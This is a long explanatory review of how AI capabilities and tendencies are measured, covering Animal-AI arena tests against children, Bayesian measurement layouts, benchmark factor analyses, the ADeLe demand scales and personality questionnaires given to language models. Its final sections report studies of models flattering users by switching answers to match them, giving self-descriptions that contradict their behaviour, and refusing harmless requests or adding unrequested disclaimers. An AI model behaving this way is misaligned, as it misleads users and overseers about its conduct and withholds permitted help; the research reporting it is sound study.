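The hand-written program can't count, yet it did as well as the average entry on quantities, presumably because more food usually means more food-coloured pixels. Passing that category is therefore weak evidence of a sense of number. Detours are more informative, because a program that always heads straight for the food fails all of them.

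### The same arena for children

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks into an online game for 52 children aged 6 to 10. They compared the children with 30 of the competition programs, leaving out any child or program that couldn't do the basic task of reaching food. The children averaged 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. Children and programs did about equally well at reaching food in an open arena and at choosing the better of two visible rewards. The children scored significantly higher in the other eight categories of task, though both did badly at tool use.

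The two best programs, ironbar and Trrrrr, scored almost the same overall, each doing better than about 22 per cent of the children, but their profiles were very different. At reaching food, ironbar was at the 97th percentile of the children and Trrrrr at the 46th. On tasks with unfamiliar colours and shapes, ironbar was at the 1st percentile and Trrrrr at the 18th.

Small changes to a task also affected the programs in ways they should not have if the programs could make detours. Trrrrr passed one detour task and failed another that differed only in where the program and the food were relative to the obstacle. When food lay behind a transparent barrier, both top programs drove into it and kept pushing. The score and the path are both overt behaviour, but only the path shows how a program failed.

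The comparison wasn't entirely even. The children had twice as long for each task, used a keyboard and had to read their speed from a display, while the programs received it as numbers. Nobody supervised the children, so a parent or sibling could have helped. Experience with video games explained differences between children better than age did. The children also did poorly at using a hook to retrieve food, although infants can solve a physical version at about 42 weeks. Players in the game can't pull the hook and have to push or reverse into it, so those scores partly measure the interface. Even so, at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so every task was possible in this form.

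In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) trained Dreamer-v3, a later method that learns a model of its surroundings and had done very well in the game Minecraft. Although they trained it on the test tasks themselves, which the original contestants had never seen, it would have placed only 25th of 64 in the competition. PPO, a standard algorithm, would have come 61st, one place below a program that acted at random. The competition's winner had used a customised version of PPO with much longer training, so PPO's poor result here reflects this particular training more than the algorithm.

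*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in the arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received images and replied with short scripts of commands such as "go" and "turn". They could complete such tasks without special training, but the children did better on the same 40 tasks. Unlike the children, the models had the handicap of receiving no new images while a script was running. Models have also improved a lot since 2024, so this result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

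### Working backwards from failures

Crosby and colleagues' results show that programs failed most object permanence tasks, but not why. A program may fail because it doesn't understand that the food still exists, forgets where the food went, or can't find its way round a wall. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, try to separate such causes by comparing results across tasks with different demands.

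Suppose a program fails to reach food hidden at the end of a long route. For simplicity, assume that it either navigates badly or lacks object permanence, that both explanations are equally likely at the start, and that its chances of success are as follows.

| Task | If it navigates badly | If it lacks object permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden food, long route | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Visible food, long route | 0.3 | 0.9 |
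| Hidden food, short route | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The first failure has a probability of 0.7 under either explanation, so it favours neither. The tester then makes the food visible and keeps the long route, and the program succeeds twice. Two successes have a probability of 0.09 for a bad navigator and 0.81 for a program without object permanence, so missing object permanence is now nine times as likely as bad navigation. Next, the program fails with hidden food and a short route, which has a probability of 0.1 for a bad navigator and 0.7 for a program without object permanence. The odds in favour of missing object permanence become 63 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent.

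The program has passed two of four tests, so its average suggests a 50 per cent chance of success on any new task. The inferred explanation gives more specific predictions of about 31 per cent when the food is hidden close by and 89 per cent when it is visible but far away.

Burden and colleagues do this with many abilities at once, each on a continuous scale, using what they call a measurement layout. This is a network of equations that connects the demands of each task, the subject's hidden traits and the chance of success. For 68 programs from the Animal-AI Olympics they used 69 simple tasks and two abilities, navigation and vision. The navigation part is

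chance of getting there = σ(ability − distance × (1 + b/2) + side bias)

where σ is the S-shaped function of item response theory, and b is 0 if the food starts in front of the program, 0.5 if it is to one side and 1 if it is behind. The estimated ability of one program, Juohmaru, was 2.5. Leaving bias aside, its chance of getting to food straight ahead is 0.82 at a distance of 1 and 0.18 at a distance of 4. At a distance of 2, the chance is 0.62 if the food is in front and 0.38 if it is behind.

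The layout multiplies this by a similar term for vision, because good steering can't make up for not seeing the food, and then allows for random noise. The side bias is closer to a propensity than to an ability, since a pull to the right helps when the food is on the right and hurts when it is on the left. A computer starts with almost no assumptions about the subject and works out which combinations of traits would make the subject's actual results likely. The uncertainty in each estimate can be large. Juohmaru's navigation ability, for example, was estimated at 2.5, give or take 1.1.

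Unlike item response theory, a measurement layout takes each task's demands as known from its design, a contrast *Beyond the high score* (2025) also draws. The layout can therefore estimate a single subject's abilities if the tasks are varied enough. The estimates also have natural units. If the tester measures distance in metres, navigation ability is in metres too, and the estimate doesn't depend on who else takes the test. This comes close to the representational measurement that Hernández-Orallo had wanted.

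### A blind trial

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition programs, so Burden and colleagues split into two teams to check the method. Team A invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks from an object permanence battery, many of them control tasks with no hidden food. Team B, which knew the battery but not the agents, built a layout with seven abilities and tried to infer each agent's strengths and weaknesses.

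Team B described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It was particularly accurate for agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as a tendency to fall into lava. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 over all 30 agents, and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose design used only features in Team B's layout.

The difference between those two errors illustrates the main objection to the method, that the inference is only as good as the assumed model of the task. Team A had designed agent 23 to track hidden objects well when they were in cups and to pass only 10 per cent of other tasks. Team B's layout had no entry for the type of task, so Team B attributed the failures to a lack of object permanence and to trouble with platforms, which were present in every object permanence task except those with cups. Burden and colleagues call this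 a reasonable mistake. It may not even have been a mistake about object permanence, since an ability that works with only one kind of apparatus is hardly an ability in Hernández-Orallo's sense.

Two agents that the team called "fraudsters" are a harder case. They simply went to where they had last seen the food. In most of the battery this was the right place, and Team B credited both with object permanence. The rule fails in tasks adapted from experiments with newly hatched chicks. In these tasks, the lights go out and the food rolls away in the dark, so an agent that heads for the food's last visible position falls into lava. But only 36 of the 586 tasks that required object permanence were like this, too few to affect the estimate much.

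Burden and colleagues reply that an imperfect layout can still be useful, and that testers can check it against held-back results. The layout predicted unseen results better than each agent's overall success rate did, both for the simulated agents and for the competition programs that passed between 20 and 70 per cent of the tasks. They also recommend designing the battery and the layout together, so that rival explanations lead to different results, and giving more weight to decisive tasks such as those based on the chick experiments.

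Designing decisive tasks is a better answer to the objection than checking predictions. If the held-back tasks come from the same battery, a layout that wrongly credits a fraudster with object permanence will still predict nearly all of the fraudster's results. Only a task on which the simple rule and the real ability would send the agent to different places can expose the error, and someone has to think of that task first. The fraudsters' overt behaviour differed from that of an agent with object permanence, though only on a small part of the battery, so they don't show that testers need to look inside the program.

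Later users of the method have met another version of the objection. According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the central choice is how to combine an item's several demands. If a subject has a 0.9 chance of meeting one demand and a 0.1 chance of meeting another, multiplying gives a 0.09 chance of success, while averaging, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, gives 0.5. The study adds that results from a single agent can't show whether the agent does well on a dimension because it is capable or because the dimension counts for more in the task, so the tester has to assume an answer.

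Measurement layouts also don't always predict better than other methods. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used them to profile language-model agents that had to cooperate and compete. The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that doesn't try to identify abilities. In such a case, the main reason to use a layout is that it offers an explanation of the scores, but the explanation depends more on the assumed model than the predictions do.

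## Scoring language models by what each question demands (2023 to 2026)

A tester can measure the demands of an Animal-AI task, such as the distance to the food, but can't measure the demands of a question about tax law or organic chemistry in the same way. Some researchers have therefore used the scores of many language models to work out which tests belong together and how hard they are. Hernández-Orallo contributed to this work but later helped develop a method that rates the demands of each question directly, so a tester can measure a single model without scores from others.

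### Factors in a population of models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao, Hernández-Orallo and a fourth colleague applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, as people do, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the differences in scores. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning (such as solving mathematical problems). Larger models scored higher on all three. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) but negatively with language modelling (−0.50), a difference that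 a single total score would hide.

The sample of 29 language models was small for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted it rather badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when researchers usually want at least 0.9. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 models. Two closely related OpenAI models scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. They account for nearly four fifths of the variation in the reasoning scores, so the factor may largely reflect how those two differed from the rest.

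Analyses of other samples have found different factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac's later analysis found one factor that strongly affects every benchmark and another that combines reading and writing with specialised knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks. This could mean that models have become more uniform, or that the ten benchmarks have more in common than the 27 HELM tasks.

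A general factor can also come from progress over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) arranges models by release date and points out that their scores on different benchmarks improve together. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 40 on test A and 50 on test B, while another scores 50 and 40. Two models from 2025 score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. Within each year, the model that is better at one test is worse at the other, so the correlation between the tests is −1. With all four models together, it is 0.88. The general factor here would mostly measure how recent a model is.

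### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume from the start that one number can describe a model. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test, because strong models soon get nearly full marks on old benchmarks and weak ones get almost nothing on new ones. Their formula has the same form as the two-parameter model of item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

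score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. As before, σ is the S-shaped function.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, at 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives scores of 23 per cent for GPT-4 and 88 per cent for GPT-5. In the 2025 data, the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year.

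The single number works fairly well, explaining 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and suggest versions with several dimensions as a good next step.

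Adding models can change the scores of models already on the scale, because the fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Suppose a model scores 73 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and an estimated difficulty of 1. Its estimated capability is then about 2. If results from new models raise the estimated difficulty to 1.5, the old model's estimated capability rises to about 2.5, although its answers are the same. Other benchmarks would normally limit such a shift. Epoch AI, the research group where three of the five authors work, uses the method for a regularly updated index of 41 benchmarks. The group tells readers that a model's score may move slightly without the model being retested.

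Fixing reference points doesn't prevent this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150, but every other model can still move relative to those two. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no question had changed. Their scale is useful for following the field over several years, but it is still population-based measurement, which Hernández-Orallo had wanted to avoid for machines.

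### How ADeLe rates questions and models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, presented a different method, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* under the same title in 2026.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, each with written instructions for rating the level of one demand in a question. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science. Another covers atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the question has already appeared in books or online. The last covers volume, which depends on how long a fully competent person would need to answer. A separate measure, unguessability,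 is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

Volume and unguessability are included because test designers often make questions harder without demanding more ability. If a model gets simple additions right 95 per cent of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time. A question that combines ten additions is therefore harder than a single addition, but it requires the same level of quantitative reasoning.

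Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5+ (very high demand), with three sample questions for every level. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are meant to be a factor of ten apart, so roughly one person in 10 should be able to answer a level 2 question and one in 100 a level 3 question.

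Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions, taken from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on all 18 rubrics, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these, three people rated each of 50 questions per rubric, settling large disagreements by discussion and small ones by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and values above 0.7 usually count as good. The people's agreement with each other had averaged 0.83 before their discussion.

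To measure a model, the tester gives it the items and draws its characteristic curve for each dimension, with demand levels in place of difficulty. An item that needs natural science at level 3 might also need logic at level 5, so a failure could be due to logic. For each level, the tester therefore keeps only the items whose other demands are no higher than that level. The model's ability is the level at which a smooth curve through the remaining points reaches a 50 per cent success rate.

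Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. That estimate used 3,785 items, and the model got 62 per cent of them right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest items 500 times would lower the model's average score below 40 per cent but wouldn't change its success rate at each level, and so wouldn't change its ability. The estimate also uses only this model's answers, so adding other models can't change it.

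A model's estimated ability might change if someone added different items, because the rule for choosing items allows other demands to be as high as the one on the curve. If the new level 5 science items also needed level 5 logic, the model might do worse on them than on the old ones, which would lower its estimated ability in science.

The 18 abilities form the model's profile, which a tester can compare directly with the demands of a question. In an example with four dimensions, Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure, because the question demands level 4 on the second dimension and the system's ability there is only 2. Comparing averages would be misleading, since the abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25. Raising the second ability to 4 would give the system about an even chance of answering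 correctly, while raising the third would make no difference.

### What the benchmarks measured

The ratings show what a benchmark demands before any model takes it. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to a dimension if its items' levels on that dimension average at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if its items average below 2 on every dimension it isn't supposed to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive and specific.

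| Benchmark | What its makers say it measures | Dimensions it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| TempReason | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge, finding patient details, arithmetic | Attention and scanning |
| OmniMath | Mathematical reasoning at Olympiad level | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information |

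The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. For instance, MedCalcBench counts as sensitive to attention with an average of exactly 2.0. Its makers also said it measures finding a patient's details in a text, which is close to attention and scanning. But the mismatch is larger for TempReason, because its everyday-knowledge items average 2.8.

The ratings also help to explain why some researchers conclude that language models can reason and others that they can't. Tests of mathematical reasoning can demand different levels of it. The model DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, where typical items demand 2 and 1 on those scales, and 13.3 per cent on OlymMATH Hard, where typical demands are around 4 and sometimes reach 5.

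The same model scored 61.8 per cent on OlymMATH Easy and 59.1 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA needs less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more scientific knowledge. Someone who treated both benchmarks as measures of reasoning would draw the wrong conclusion from the lower GPQA score.

### What size and step-by-step reasoning changed

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, ranging from Babbage-002, which got 10 per cent of the items right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84 per cent. Larger models had higher knowledge scores. The smaller DeepSeek models, trained on the output of a much larger one, had relatively low knowledge scores. The gains from size were marginal between the two largest models in both the Llama and the DeepSeek families.

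Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, did much better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They also did better at identifying relevant information and at understanding other minds, even with only 7 billion parameters. The result for understanding other minds is less certain, because only around 300 items tested this ability. A plausible explanation for the improvement is that questions about beliefs often require the solver to separate what is true from what each character thinks is true.

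The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to reason, because the models also had different output limits. Zhou and colleagues allowed the reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the others 2,000. They asked the others to reason step by step, but some of those models might have solved more problems with a higher limit.

These 15 models are now old. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the project, mentions GPT-5 among reasoning models that show gains but doesn't give its profile. Newer models would be hard to place because the battery has very few good items at level 5 or above. The model o1 succeeded fairly often even at the top level, so some abilities above 5 come from extending a curve beyond the data. To keep the curves from levelling off, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and gave it half the total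 weight, so an ability of 6 depends partly on that choice. They propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10+ that would keep old and new scores comparable.

### Predicting answers to new questions

To test how well the ratings predict results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Each forest used an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They compared this method with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model they had trained on the full text of the questions.

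The table gives the chance that each predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The averages give more weight to models that answered more items correctly.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Summary of words | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
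| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama predicted success as well as the demand levels did. On new benchmarks, the demand levels predicted it clearly better, and their estimated probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, with an average error of 0.04 against the Llama's 0.12. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training a predictor on the demand levels took about four seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

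Microsoft's article gives an accuracy of about 88 per cent for predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure seems to come from the two models' values on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, which measure the chance of ranking a success above a failure rather than the share of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the values were 0.83 and 0.82. For o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the value fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Prediction was therefore weaker for the kind of model that later became standard, though harder items might improve it.

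The predictions support the ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles, because the random forest never uses a profile. It is trained on thousands of one model's past successes and failures, and might learn that the model does badly when volume and logic are both high. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the dimensions predicted nearly as well as all 18, so good predictions don't show that the 18 are separate abilities. Ability profiles also leave out tendencies such as caution, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have since added to the prediction.

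### Speed, memory and the length of reasoning

In the 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues write that "working memory" and "processing speed" are "not very insightful for AI systems", citing Hernández-Orallo's book in support. The book counts cognitive processing among the behavioural features to be measured, but the two positions may be consistent, since a tester could measure a trait without learning much from it.

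The problem with measuring speed is that the result depends on the equipment. If an operator moves a model to a chip that is twice as fast, the model will give the same answers in half the time. The measurement is still useful to someone who has to wait for the answer, but it describes the model and the chip together. A person's reaction time doesn't have this problem, because nobody can move a mind to a faster brain.

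How much a question demands of a model's memory depends on what text the model still has available. If a tester types 30 digits and asks a model to repeat them, the digits remain in the text it is processing, so the task is more like copying from a page than remembering. A harder test would name the contents of five boxes, describe 20 swaps between them and ask what is in the third box. A model that may write out its reasoning can record the contents after every swap, but if the tester allows only a one-word answer, the model has to keep track internally. A large difference between the two results would reveal something about how the model works, and the tester could find it from overt behaviour alone.

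Other researchers have kept memory in their profiles. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* includes working memory as a capability with its own levels of demand. This makes sense for describing jobs, since a task may require keeping several things in mind, whoever does it. But the same score may not mean the same thing for a person and a model.

ADeLe also takes some account of processing. One of its 18 dimensions is attention and scanning, and its volume rubric is based on the time a person would need. These describe what a question requires, and the profile shows how well a model performs as the requirement increases. The profile does not take into account how long the model itself takes.

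The number of tokens a model writes before it answers is a better measure of effort than seconds, because a faster chip doesn't change it. But the number depends partly on the operator's settings. Zhou and colleagues, for example, ran o1 with its reasoning effort set to "low". Developers can also train a model to be brief or thorough, so a difference in token counts between two models may be little more than a difference in style. Comparisons within one model, with the settings unchanged, are safer. If a model writes 200 tokens for easy items and 5,000 for hard ones, the increase probably reflects the work the items require.

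Human response times could provide an independent check. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The time people need for a task is therefore a good guide to whether a model can do it, but this doesn't show that models also work longer on tasks that take people longer. A tester would have to compare a model's token counts with people's times, item by item, to find out. A strong correlation would suggest that the same items take more work for both, although long questions could also produce one because they take more reading and writing.

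Longer reasoning is also not clearly better or worse than shorter reasoning. If two models solve the same problem, one in 300 tokens and the other in 3,000, the first is more efficient, but the second may make fewer mistakes on harder problems if its extra steps include checking. Testers should therefore report length alongside accuracy rather than add it to an ability score.

### A model as the rater

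One objection to ADeLe is that a language model rates the questions used to test language models. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 subjects, and its results were the easiest to predict. Its ratings are probably not the reason, because a predictor that never saw them and used only a summary of each question's words also did best on GPT-4o. A likelier cause is how Zhou and colleagues cleaned the battery. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers, and Zhou and colleagues removed about 12 per cent of the items because the two graders didn't clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. This may have made GPT-4o's results more regular than those of the other models.

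Changing the rater made fairly little difference. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human ratings almost as well as GPT-4o's did (0.83 against 0.86) and predicted results about equally well. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model averaged 0.74 agreement and predicted results moderately worse. The ratings therefore don't depend on one company's model, though two large models trained on similar text could share errors.

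The human check was limited because its five participants were all co-authors of the paper and some items were beyond their expertise. The agreement index is also less strict than it looks. By its usual formula, two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale score about 0.83, so an average of 0.86 could arise even if GPT-4o was often one level away from the human rating. One level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can answer.

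The ratings must still contain real information, since they predict success on new benchmarks. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same scales, again with GPT-4o as the rater, to choose smaller sets of questions for testing models. Small random errors in the ratings matter little for these uses because they tend to cancel out over many questions. They matter more when someone uses a single question's rating to decide whether to trust a model with that question.

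### Human concepts and human difficulty

The dimensions come from research on people, animals and AI, and Zhou and colleagues chose them partly because people can understand them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that all taxonomies are "culture-laden". They expect to add dimensions as AI develops, but require the new ones to be understandable too. A model might have an ability that affects its answers but that no familiar word describes, and no rubric would cover it.

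Factor analysis starts from the scores, so it could in principle discover an unfamiliar ability, but researchers still have to name the factors and usually choose familiar names. Burnell and colleagues concede that the naming is somewhat subjective. With ADeLe, researchers at least define each dimension before any model takes the test.

The levels also depend on people. The knowledge levels roughly follow the stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and the rule for all the scales is based on how many people could answer a question. Zhou and colleagues call their measurements "non-populational", which is true in that no other AI system affects a model's score, but the human population still helps define the units. This is a step back from the C-test, whose difficulty scale did not depend on anyone's performance.

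They gained a lot in exchange, because nobody knows how to calculate that kind of difficulty for a legal question. But a human order of difficulty would not suit a machine that has trouble with different tasks than people do. Few people can multiply two 12-digit numbers in their heads, so the human rule would give the task a high level, yet any calculator can do it. The calculator's curve would stay high across the quantitative scale, although the calculator can't solve the simplest word problem. For the 15 language models, success fell as demand rose, which is some evidence that the human order suits them. They learned from human writing, though, and the order might not suit a system that didn't.

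### Whether the levels are evenly spaced

Zhou and colleagues intend their levels to form a ratio scale, like length, with a true zero, so that a question at level 6 would demand twice as much as one at level 3. They say the pace of increase on each scale is a rule of thumb that others could calibrate properly.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attempts this by estimating what share of the world's population could answer each item. It compares two formulas for turning that share, p, into a level:

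original rule of thumb: level = log_B(√B / p)

revised rule: level = −log_B(p)

Success becomes B times rarer with each level. With B = 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer has level 2.5 under the original rule and 2 under the revised one. The revision lowers every level by 0.5, which preserves the differences between levels but changes their ratios. Two questions at levels 6 and 3 would move to 5.5 and 2.5, so the first would demand 2.2 times as much as the second instead of twice as much. The estimates of p come partly from a language model, so they don't replace a test on people.

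Zhou and colleagues' explanation of what happens when a demand doubles also conflicts with their fitted curves. They say that doubling a demand halves the log odds of success, which are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. Log odds of zero mean a 50 per cent chance, and repeatedly halving a positive number never brings it to zero. Taken literally, then, a model that starts above 50 per cent would stay above it however hard the questions became. But the fitted curves do fall below 50 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues use the point where they cross it to define ability.

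The good predictions support the order of the levels but provide almost no evidence about the distances between them, because each decision tree in the random forest only tests whether a demand is above or below some cut-off. If someone relabelled levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the forest would predict practically the same results.

The ability scores depend more on the distances between levels, because those distances affect the shape of the fitted curve. Changing them usually wouldn't alter the finding that model A is better than model B at logic, at least if A does better at every level. But a claim that a model is better at logic than at natural science would not hold up under such a change, because it requires level 4 to mean the same on both scales. The levels in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* also rise by constant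 multiples, but the paper doesn't assume that level 4 in working memory equals level 4 in understanding other minds.

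## Personality and other tendencies as measurable traits of AI (2023 to 2026)

An ability profile like ADeLe's shows what a language model can do, but not whether it tends to gamble or to agree with whoever is asking. Hernández-Orallo wanted to measure such tendencies too, because equally able subjects can behave differently. Researchers first tested language models for them using questionnaires that psychologists had written for people.

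### Personality questionnaires for language models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave two questionnaires to 18 models. Both measure the Big Five, the traits personality researchers use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One has 300 statements and the other 44. The subject rates how well each statement, such as "I am the life of the party", describes them.

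Psychologists check a questionnaire by comparing many people's answers, but here each model was a single subject. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore varied each model's answers by putting a short biography before every statement and asking the model to answer in a way that matched it. A biography might mention a favourite holiday or a job in an animal shelter. With 50 biographies and 25 combinations of wording, they gave each model the tests 1,250 times.

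Training to follow instructions affected the results most. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.05 on average in PaLM 62B, which lacked this training, and at 0.87 in a version of the same size that had it. Among models with this training, larger ones generally gave more consistent answers.

Serapio-García and colleagues could also set the traits by prompt, using 104 adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". In the largest PaLM model, changing a trait from the lowest setting to the highest moved its score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. They also had four models write social media posts under the same prompts, and a separate program rated the personality in the posts. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

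The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. A prompt that makes a model play an extremely anxious character affects both its questionnaire answers and its posts. The high correlation between the two shows that the models kept to the description in both tasks, but it is weak evidence about how a model behaves without an assigned character.

### When self-description and conduct differ

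Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their decisions in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model was told that good cards brought rewards and bad cards brought penalties, then chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The study counted changing the answer to match the user's opinion as sycophancy, or undue agreement.

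Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 per cent of its links in the human direction. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on their sycophancy.

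The Big Five may be the wrong tool for predicting what a model will do, since they predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the particular act they were going to test, for instance whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were part of one conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty about confidence, which is within the usual range for people's intentions and behaviour. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at 0.07 at most.

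Most of this agreement disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a positive link overall. The correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' statements about sycophancy stayed fairly similar across conversations, but their sycophantic behaviour varied. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the earlier answers, when still present in the conversation, had influenced what the models did next.

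A fourth task tested whether models associate social groups with stereotyped qualities. The more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, with a correlation of −0.59 in one conversation and −0.66 across two. A tester could in principle use such a stable relationship for prediction, but only by treating a firmer stated intention to avoid bias as a sign of more stereotyped associations.

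Contreras (2026) suspected that questionnaires designed for humans might not capture how models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras wrote 300 new items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five consistent groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

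The new questionnaire was excellent by the usual checks of reliability, but the models' self-descriptions barely matched the judgments of 151 people who rated samples of the models' replies. The two correlated at only 0.09 on average, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 when people describe themselves and others rate them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

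The human ratings were noisy and covered replies to only 20 prompts, but noise can't explain the whole gap. Raters judged guardedness the most consistently of any trait, yet those ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with self-description.

Contreras also had three language models judge the replies. For responsiveness, the models' ratings correlated with the self-descriptions at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. A researcher who used only language models as judges would have concluded that the responsiveness part of the questionnaire worked. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04), so the finding needs to be replicated.

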